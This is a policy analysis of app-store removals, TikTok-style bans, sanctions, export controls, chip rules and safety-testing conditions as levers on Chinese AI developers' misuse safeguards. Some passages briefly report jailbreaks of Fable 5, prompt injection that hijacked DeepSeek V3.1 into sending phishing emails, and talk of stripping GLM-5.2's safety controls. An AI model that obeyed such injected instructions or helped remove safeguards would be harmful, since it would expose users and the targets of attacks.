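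By August, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both eventually refused to remove it. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection says in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that it will complain under Article 20, which sends the dispute back to each store's own complaints system. It could then try out-of-court settlement under Article 21, but the result would not bind the stores. No outcome appears to be public. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, describes European enforcement against DeepSeek as "at an impasse."

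He also thinks Kamp chose the wrong tool. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his proposal that regulators use ordinary GDPR powers first and keep binding orders, under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, for uncooperative companies with no European base. The store would then not have to act as a judge, and the order could be appealed. This is a better procedure, but Article 9 only sets out what an order must contain. The regulator's power to issue one must come from another law, and the GDPR's powers are aimed at companies that process the data, which may not include a store that merely lists the app.

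A notice about misuse safeguards would be even harder for a store to judge. Apple can read DeepSeek's privacy policy, but it can't easily find out whether a developer tested if its model would help users work with pathogens. A store would have more reason to act on the notice if it followed a formal decision against the developer, such as an AI Office order to withdraw the model. British courts can already order stores to restrict an app under the Online Safety Act, but only if the Act covers the service.

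### How the TikTok law made stores liable

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which forbids app stores and internet hosts to distribute, maintain or update certain foreign-controlled apps for people in the United States. The act named TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and gave them 270 days to arrange a sale that would end Chinese control.

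The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user who accessed or updated the app because of the violation, according to the House text in AGORA's *21st Century Peace through Strength Act, Division D ("Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications")* (2024). A store that let one million people download TikTok would risk $5 billion. If all 170 million American users counted, the maximum would be:

170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion

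The Justice Department can't use the Act to penalise the users themselves.

TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban began. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny, a test for laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Such a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court held that the law met this test as a way to prevent China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million Americans.

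The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The Court did not rely on this argument, because it found that Congress would have passed the law to address data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was pleased by the omission, writing that what one person considers "covert content manipulation" another may consider "editorial discretion."

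Few in government then wanted to enforce the ban. President Biden said he would not enforce it on his last day in office, and Fitzhenry (2025) complained in *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* that Donald Trump had promised a deal to save TikTok. TikTok shut down in the United States and came back "before many users even missed it," according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days and kept renewing the pause for a year, although the Act allows only one extension of up to 90 days. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture and kept a stake just below the 20% at which Chinese ownership would have counted as foreign control under the Act.

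Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for almost four weeks, until the Attorney General assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. People who already had the app could still use it. The possible fines were evidently large enough to worry the companies even when the government had no plan to collect them. But a president who can suspend the law for a year can also use it as leverage in negotiations, so the law is a less dependable safeguard than one would expect from its penalties.

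### Whether the law could cover a chatbot

The Act applies to every app that ByteDance operates, so it would automatically cover the company's chatbot, Doubao, if ByteDance offered it to Americans. It covers another company's apps only if the president determines that the company presents a significant threat to national security. The company must also be controlled by a foreign adversary, and any company headquartered in China counts as controlled by one. Finally, it must operate an app or website with more than one million monthly users, where people can post content and see others' posts.

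DeepSeek's chatbot probably doesn't meet the last condition, because it answers each user privately. A public gallery of users' conversations might change that. Tencent would be easier to cover because the definition applies to the company's services as a whole. It runs WeChat, a huge social network, so the president could arguably designate its separate chatbot, Yuanbao, even if nobody posts anything there.

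The procedure is also slow. The president must send Congress a public report at least 30 days before making the determination, and the ban starts 270 days after the determination. By the end of those 300 days, the developer could have released several successors to the model that caused the alarm.

The remedy also does little to address misuse. If DeepSeek sold its American app to an American company and cut its ties with the new owner, the app would become legal, even if the same model kept giving the same dangerous answers. The Act would not normally cover model weights either. When an American company runs downloaded weights in its own product, DeepSeek does not operate that product. The ban on hosting extends to an app's source code, but a court would have to read that term very broadly to include weights on Hugging Face.

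Congress could write a new law for chatbots that give dangerous help, but the TikTok ruling would be a weak precedent for it. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis. A ban based on a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent depends on the content of its answers, so judges might apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths is surely compelling, but removing the whole app would also block harmless uses, such as help with homework and recipes. A requirement to monitor accounts for signs of an attack might be easier to defend.

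### Store rules about what an app produces

Apple and Google can also remove apps under their own rules, without waiting for a regulator. Since early 2024, Google has required developers of generative AI apps to prevent prohibited output and to let users report offensive content inside the app. Its examples of violations include nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and malicious code. The policy applies to American and Chinese developers alike, so a store can base a rule on an app's safeguards rather than on its ownership or data handling.

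Apple has applied a similar idea case by case. In 2023 it held up an update to BlueMail, an email app with a writing tool based on OpenAI's technology, because the tool might produce material unsuitable for children. Apple approved the update after the developer assured it that the app moderated content.

The clearest recent enforcement was against apps that can digitally undress people in photographs. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple removed 28 of them and Google suspended others. The rules therefore had some force, but all these apps had passed the stores' review, and the stores acted only after an outside investigation.

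Apps from powerful companies seem harder to remove. That same month, three US senators asked Apple and Google to take down X and Grok over the sexualised images. Both apps were still available when X restricted the feature a few days later.

Google's rule on malicious code could in principle have been a better basis for removing the DeepSeek app than Kamp's privacy claim. R1 failed Cisco's test completely, which would have justified a closer look at the app, although Cisco tested only the model and the app may have had extra filters.

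App reviewers are poorly placed to do that kind of testing. Judging whether a chatbot gives useful help with a pathogen takes specialists, whereas a reviewer can identify an undressing app from its advertising and one test photograph. The developer can also change the model on its servers after approval without sending the store a new version of the app.

Stores could more easily enforce simple conditions, such as the developer having a legal representative in the EU, though a representative does not make a model safer. DeepSeek appointed one within a week of a Greek order in May 2025, according to Christakis and Raj.

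Developers can also meet an app store's standards by changing only the app. Apple removed Parler, a social network, in January 2021 because it moderated violent posts poorly. Parler returned that spring with stricter filtering in its iPhone app than on its website. An AI developer could similarly add filters to its phone app and leave its API unchanged.

### What removal leaves in place

Removing apps does most to stop people who want something quick and easy. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph may give up if the store has no app for it. Someone writing code to break into a company's network is probably working on a computer, through an API or with downloaded weights, so losing the phone app would hardly affect them.

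Phone users can get around a removal by opening the chatbot's website in a browser, and owners of Android phones can often install the app from outside Google's store. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft's finding that in several regions DeepSeek appears to come preinstalled on, or built into, Chinese phones such as Huawei's. Existing users usually keep the app but stop getting updates through the store, so removal can leave them with security flaws the developer has already fixed.

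App stores also cannot stop people from copying models. The 960% rise in DeepSeek's downloads during 2025 was in model files downloaded from Hugging Face, not phone apps.

Removing DeepSeek's app does not remove DeepSeek models from other companies' products. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to get users' permission before sharing their personal data with another company's AI. A developer that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers shares nothing with DeepSeek, so the rule does not require it to tell users which model it uses.

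The model's weaknesses can still affect those users. Christakis describes CAISI tests from 2025 in which malicious instructions hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 and made it send phishing emails in 48% of trials, compared with none for GPT-5. V3.1 is now an old model, but an email assistant built on it could expose people to the same attack even in a country where both stores had banned DeepSeek's app.

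## Sanctions, export controls and import rules

The US government can't make DeepSeek test its models, but it can forbid American companies from supplying DeepSeek, paying it or using its products. Congress and successive presidents created these trade powers mainly to deal with weapons, spying and hostile states. In 2026 officials repeatedly considered using them against Chinese AI laboratories, and in June they used one against an American laboratory.

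A trade measure gives a foreign developer a reason to improve its safeguards only if the developer loses something it values and can get it back by improving them. None of the five American instruments in the table currently works that way.

| Instrument | What it restricts | Who has to obey | Effect on a foreign developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending a listed organisation American goods, software or technology | Its suppliers, in any country | None required |
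| Financial sanctions | Paying a sanctioned company or dealing with its property | Americans and, in practice, most large banks | None required |
| Supply-chain powers | Using technology from foreign adversaries in the United States | American buyers, sellers and hosts | Commerce could set conditions, mostly for the American host |
| Export controls on models | Sending a model abroad and, on a disputed reading, letting foreigners use it | Mostly American developers | None, though they can change an American developer's safeguards |
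| Chip controls | Supplying advanced chips, or large amounts of computing power from them | Chipmakers and data centres | None, but they may slow the developer |

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In November 2026 the department added Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia because they might divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send these firms anything that US export rules cover, and officials will presume that applications should be denied.

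A committee of several US government departments approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of June 2026, the administration had not blacklisted them because it was wary of worsening tensions with Beijing.

A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to get American chips and software. But the list restricts only what people send to a company, so Americans could still download DeepSeek's weights and build products on them.

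Z.ai's case shows that putting a company on the Entity List does little to restrict the models it publishes. The Commerce Department listed the company, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 because it said Zhipu's research helped China's military. Seventeen months later Z.ai published GLM-5.2, at the time the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Giving the model better safeguards could not have got Z.ai off the list, because the listing had nothing to do with safeguards.

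### Financial sanctions

Sanctions are harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency and have the Treasury freeze a foreign company's American property and forbid Americans to deal with the company. Banks outside the United States usually drop sanctioned customers too, because they don't want to lose access to dollars.

Moonshot would lose its American API customers, any revenue it shares with American hosting companies and probably some foreign investors. The threat is serious because these losses would hurt the hosted part of its business, but the free files would stay in circulation. A laboratory that had already lost its foreign revenue would also have less reason to listen to foreign complaints about safety.

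### Chinese models in American products

A 2019 executive order, in effect an import rule, lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk. The department used it in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars.

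In 2025 the department considered taking a similar step for AI by blocking access to the software of Chinese open-model developers, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

Kaspersky's software soon becomes useless without updates, so banning them was enough to push customers away. Kimi K3 works indefinitely without any contact with Moonshot, so the Commerce Department would have to give orders to the American companies that host the model or build it into products. Such orders could protect a hospital from a hidden flaw in its own software, but not from an intruder who uses K3 to attack it, because the intruder is not part of the hospital's supply chain.

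Under the supply-chain rules, Commerce can allow a transaction on conditions instead of prohibiting it. It could, for instance, let an American cloud company offer K3 only if the company monitored requests for signs of an attack. This would require the host to add safeguards without requiring Moonshot to change anything.

### The June order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went only to selected defenders, while Fable 5 was public and had much stricter safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

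On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), an essay in Lawfare, calls this the first use of American export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

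Geoblocking could not have solved this problem. A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco would have needed a licence and an American colleague in the same office would not, but their requests would have looked the same to Anthropic. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide.

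Commerce let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

The order led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to a weaker model and mistakenly flags more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

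It is much less clear that the order kept a dangerous ability from anyone. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. If the claim is right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done this particular task with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

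### Whether access counts as an export

Export controls normally apply when something crosses a border. If someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on a server, often in the United States, and only text travels. Tech Policy Press distinguishes such access to a capability from possession of the technology behind it.

In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls Commerce's current position novel. It also points out that Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that authority.

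The government's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is that a rival could use distillation, collecting enough of the model's answers to train a similar one. Access then starts to look like a slow way of handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules already reject a close parallel in software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

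The order also fit its stated legal basis poorly, because Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. A software company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the rule supported the order.

Even if Commerce's theory is correct, it gives the department no similar power over Moonshot's service. Commerce could stop Anthropic from answering foreigners because Anthropic is an American company, but Moonshot answers them from outside the United States.

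### What Chinese competitors gained

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone download and run the model. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models." Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its own system as free from the risk of export controls. R Street thinks the shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off an American model overnight.

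Chinese developers probably gained more in reputation than in immediate sales. Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter had been growing since late 2024, when it was under 2%. Graylin and Rosenwasser put it at roughly 61% of usage among the top models by the time of the shutdown. On a different measure, it was about 53% in late November, so the available figures show no lasting jump. However, these figures would not capture a foreign bank's quiet decision never to depend on a single American supplier.

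Any customers who switched to downloaded weights moved from a monitored service to a model with no monitoring. R Street reports that within weeks, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip GLM-5.2's safety controls. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that controlling too much can be as damaging as controlling too little. The June order is a good example, because it applied to one of the best-guarded models available and made less guarded ones more attractive.

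### The accusations against Moonshot

By July the government's attention had turned to China. In February Anthropic had published an account of an alleged large-scale distillation campaign against its models, and on 8 July the State Department warned American companies about Chinese models, according to the website The State of AI. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, and four days later reports emerged that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

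Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the United States could sanction foreign models found to be stealing from American companies. He then wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table," Uren reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale and of switching between ways of accessing them to avoid detection.

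Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, and that it had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, probably for training (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The US bars sales of those chips to Chinese firms. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June and fifteen in July before K3's launch:

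3 + 15 = 18 days

Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only near the end of K3's training. Other American models had been available for much longer, so the broader accusation does not depend on Fable. But Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks distillation's importance is overstated. Ball's doubt deserves particular weight because his employer would benefit from action against Moonshot.

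The industry quickly objected. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* quotes it as opposing "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models." Although OpenAI and Google mostly sell access to closed models, they joined over the weekend, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

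By December, the threats had led to little action against the laboratories themselves. In August the administration left open-weight models out of its voluntary review, and Moonshot appears not to have been sanctioned or added to the Entity List. The Commerce Department instead acted against companies that supply computing power. One of the firms it listed with Megaspeed was Speedmatrix, which had operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

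American laboratories' own defences may have had more effect than the threats. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

Punishing distillation would do little about misuse. Moonshot could meet the government's main complaint by no longer using American models' answers, and still publish a dangerous model that it had trained entirely on its own.

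### Legal protection for published weights

American export rules do not cover technology or software already published for anyone to use and share. This exclusion lets people send textbooks, research papers and open-source code across borders without government permission. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the Commerce Department followed the same principle in January 2025, when it issued a rule on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule four months later.

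K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This raises a small doubt about whether K3's weights count as published, because the exclusion requires that the publisher place no restrictions on further dissemination. But anyone may still copy K3 and give it to others, so the government would have a weak case for treating the weights as unpublished.

Commerce wrote the exclusion and could narrow it. In 2020 it did this for files ready to make a gun on a 3D printer, which remain under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would bind Meta before it published a model, and perhaps Hugging Face when it sent copies abroad. It would not stop Moonshot from uploading a model in China. An August 2026 essay in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow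 China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

Sanctions law has an exception for "informational materials," such as books, films and news reports. The Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) bars the president from using the act to restrict their import or export in any format. In 2020, a federal judge blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok downloads, partly because of this exception. The Commerce Department had based that ban on IEEPA, which also underlies its supply-chain powers. Congress avoided the problem in 2024 by passing a separate law on foreign-controlled apps.

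Whether weights are informational materials is uncertain. They contain what a model learned from text and images, but people use them as working software. The Treasury has traditionally applied the exception only to finished works, not to services that produce something new for a customer. A free download of K3 is therefore more likely to be protected than a paid subscription to Moonshot's API. This is the reverse of what would best prevent misuse, because sanctions would have a weaker legal basis against downloaded copies, which Moonshot cannot monitor, than against the API, which it can.

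The First Amendment could protect weights even if both exceptions failed. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include constitutional protections anyway. Courts have required such protections in film censorship since the 1960s. A censor must decide quickly, and to stop a film must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. An AI licensing office that could take a year to decide on an application would probably not meet those requirements.

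Moonshot has no First Amendment rights for what it does in China, but Americans who want to receive its work may have some. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The mail in that case included a magazine from Beijing. The government would answer that a model, unlike a magazine, can be used to break into a computer network. A court might accept a narrow rule for models with proven dangerous abilities much more readily than a ban on all Chinese models.

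### Where export controls can still work

Export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A chokepoint is something that many users or suppliers depend on and a few companies control. Published weights are not chokepoints, because nobody controls all the copies.

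By that reasoning, the government should look at what a laboratory still needs before it publishes.

| Possible chokepoint | Who controls it | Does it still work after publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights of American models | The developer | No |
| Answers from American models, for distillation | A few American laboratories | Only for the next model |
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and a few other companies | Only for the next model and for running large models |
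| Rented computing power | Cloud companies and data centres | The same |
| Copies of published weights | Nobody | No |

American laboratories already guard their models' answers for commercial reasons, so controls on those answers would reinforce what they already do. The government could share warnings about suspicious accounts or punish resellers that help Chinese laboratories hide. But a stricter rule would have the same nationality problem as the June order unless it named particular laboratories instead of covering every foreigner.

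Chips are a better chokepoint because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. A laboratory training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for weeks, so it is much easier to notice than someone who rents a single server for an attack.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese laboratories had been getting around American chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres must also investigate who owns and controls their customers, and sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

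Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. With evenly spaced releases, the average age of its newest model is half the interval between them:

6 ÷ 2 = 3 months, against 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months

The rule could therefore give defenders about three extra months, on average, before they face Moonshot's latest abilities. They would get less time if another laboratory published a comparable model sooner.

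The rule may also encourage laboratories to build models that are cheaper to run. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect and says that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match others with two to three trillion. Z.ai must have started work on the design much earlier, but a shortage of chips makes such efficiency more valuable. A model of that size needs about 375 gigabytes of memory when compressed as heavily as K3, roughly a quarter of what K3 needs. If Z.ai publishes the weights, as it has with earlier GLM models, more people will be able to run them privately.

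A laboratory cannot regain access to chips by making its models safer. Z.ai would face the same restrictions even if it filtered every dangerous document out of its training data. The rule is useful for safeguards mainly as leverage, because the government now controls access to chips that Chinese laboratories badly want.

### Licences that depend on safeguards

Commerce could use that leverage by licensing a laboratory's access to chips on condition that the laboratory guards against misuse. The useful conditions would apply before the laboratory publishes a model's weights. It might have to let CAISI examine the finished model with its refusals removed, and keep the weights private if the model gave serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

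Rented chips would suit such a deal better than sold ones, because Commerce can do little about how a server is used once Nvidia has shipped it, while a data centre can cut off a tenant the same day. Even so, a laboratory could keep its promises for a year and then publish a dangerous model when it no longer needed the chips, and Commerce could then only punish the laboratory. The department would also struggle to see what the laboratory trained on Chinese chips at home.

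Companies have changed their behaviour to escape American trade restrictions before. In 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telephone-equipment maker that depended on their parts. ZTE had to halt its main operations, and within months it agreed to pay $1 billion, replace its leadership and accept compliance monitors chosen by the department. In 2024 the department put the Canadian company Sandvine on the Entity List for helping Egypt to censor the internet. It removed Sandvine eight months later, after the company began leaving countries with poor human-rights records.

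Both companies had to meet conditions that Commerce could check, and both had a lot to lose. A conditional licence for Moonshot could work similarly if the company needed American chips as much as ZTE needed American parts. But Beijing might not let Moonshot accept one. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that after Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying them, even though the H200 outperforms the domestic chips they could get.

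American politics may be the bigger obstacle. The House Select Committee on the CCP supports the November rule because it wants to keep the best chips from Chinese firms altogether. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." He would presumably oppose giving a Chinese laboratory a licence even if it had better safeguards.

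Conditions are easier to apply to American developers, as the June order showed. Soon afterwards, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangements as a de facto licensing system. So far, trade powers have added safeguards mostly to hosted American models, which already had more of them than their Chinese competitors.

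### Retaliation and trade law

China can retaliate against American trade measures with its own. On 22 June 2026, after the US expanded a list of Chinese firms with alleged military links, China barred exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris and two rare-earth producers among them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and American manufacturers need those metals for motors, magnets and weapons. The risk of such retaliation helps explain why the US administration hesitated to list DeepSeek.

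World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are less of a constraint. They generally forbid a government to treat another member's goods worse than its own, and members have made similar commitments for many services, but governments can depart from these rules to protect essential security interests. The United States insists that it alone decides when its security is at stake. WTO panels rejected that view in 2022 in disputes over US steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to a body that has been unable to hear cases since 2019, which left the rulings without legal force.

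A government that wanted to comply with trade rules would do better to regulate dangerous models from any country than to single out one country's models. In 2005 the WTO's highest tribunal accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that the ban also applied to American companies taking bets on horse races. China could make a similar complaint if the United States required misuse tests for K3 but left Meta's Muse Spark Open out of its review. MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for models from any country, which would avoid that problem.

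Some retaliation against sanctions might reduce misuse. China's draft export controls would give laboratories an automatic licence to publish the weights of their strongest models, and China could respond to American sanctions by withdrawing that licence. This would deprive foreign companies of cheap models that many of them rely on, but it would also keep the next model from anyone hoping to use it for an attack.

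## Market-access conditions and agreements with China

A Western government could let Chinese laboratories keep their Western customers if their models pass a safety test, an option that sanctions do not offer. MacCarthy wants the United States to allow a model into the American market only if it meets U.S. safety requirements, whether it is open or closed, foreign or domestic. He argues that Washington has removed a reason for China to cooperate on AI risks by exempting open models from review.

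The EU's AI Act already has part of this design, because its duties for models with systemic risk apply regardless of the developer's nationality or how it releases the model. But under the Act the developer tests its own model, and nobody has to approve the result before release. MacCarthy's version would add an outside review and ban models that fail it.

### Who would test, and when

MacCarthy does not name a testing body. CAISI is the obvious American candidate, since it has already tested several Chinese models and took only a week to publish its first results on Kimi K3's hacking skills. Testing a model for biological-weapons risks would probably take longer and need more specialists.

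Testers would have to examine more than a model's answers to typed questions. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says much of the danger lies in the "harness," the software that lets a model run code and act on its own. A fair test of a downloadable model would therefore supply a harness and remove the model's refusals beforehand, as a capable misuser would.

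The developer of a hosted model could take the test at any time before selling access in the market. An open-weight developer would have to take it before publishing the files anywhere, because published files can't be recalled if the model fails.

| When the model fails | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer adds safeguards and tries again | The developer removes the dangerous ability or keeps the weights private |
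| After release | The developer repairs the service or withdraws it | Hosts and repositories in the market drop the model, but existing copies keep working |

A government would also have to decide what to do about businesses that had already built a failed model into their products. It could give them a few months to replace the model, or let them keep it if they monitored its use. The government's remaining leverage over the developer would be to bar its next model from the market until the developer agreed to test before publishing.

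### What a laboratory would gain by taking the test

Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a new model every six months, and each model earns money only until the next one is released. The laboratory earns $20 million a month in China and other places that do not require the test. The test costs $5 million and takes one month. The dollar figures are invented, but Moonshot has been releasing major models about every six months, and a review under Washington's voluntary programme can reportedly last up to 30 days.

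A laboratory that only sells API access can launch in China immediately and in the West a month later. A laboratory that publishes weights has to delay its launch everywhere to take the test before release, because people in the West can download the files the day it posts them in China.

The gain from taking the test, compared with giving up the Western market, is:

gain = W × (6 − d) − T − E × d

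W is monthly revenue from Western customers and hosts, d is the delay in months, T is the cost of the test, and E is monthly revenue elsewhere. The last term is zero for the laboratory that sells only API access.

In this example, the laboratory would earn $20 million a month in the West. A second laboratory publishes its weights, and Western hosts earn $10 million a month by running its model. The hosts pay the laboratory $3 million of that, a 30% share, which is the most Moonshot was reportedly seeking. A third laboratory also publishes its weights but charges nobody in the West.

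| | Sells API access | Publishes weights, charges hosts | Publishes weights, charges nobody in the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western revenue in the five months after the test | $100 million | $15 million | $0 |
| Cost of the test | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Revenue lost elsewhere through the delay | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Gain from taking the test | $95 million | −$10 million | −$25 million |

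The API seller has a strong incentive to take the test. The laboratory that charges hosts would do better to skip it, even though American hosts would then have to drop its model. Taking the test would lose this laboratory $5 million even if the government paid for it, because the delay costs more than the test. A faster test would help more, since the laboratory would break even at a delay of about 17 days. The third laboratory has no Western revenue to protect, so no test could be quick or cheap enough to attract it.

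Moonshot and DeepSeek both sell API access and publish weights. In this example, a laboratory with both kinds of Western revenue would gain $90 million by taking the test, so the condition could strongly influence some open-weight developers. Its influence would grow as more of them charge the companies that host their models, as Webster notes Alibaba has sought to do with Qwen 3.8.

These calculations assume that the model passes. If the API seller's model failed, the seller could add filters and resubmit it. An open-weight developer might have to remove hacking skills that also make its model good at programming, which would lose it customers in every market. Laboratories whose models are the most dangerous to publish would therefore have the least reason to submit them.

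### The talks of September and November 2026

MacCarthy hoped that talks between the United States and China could deal with developers and servers outside American jurisdiction. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two countries had agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

The talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang. All four were economic officials, and they also discussed trade and investment.

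Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China did not immediately accept, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence and does not describe the proposal. But after President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and another AI dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

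Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that US officials intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents with China, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government appears to have said publicly that the two discussed open weights.

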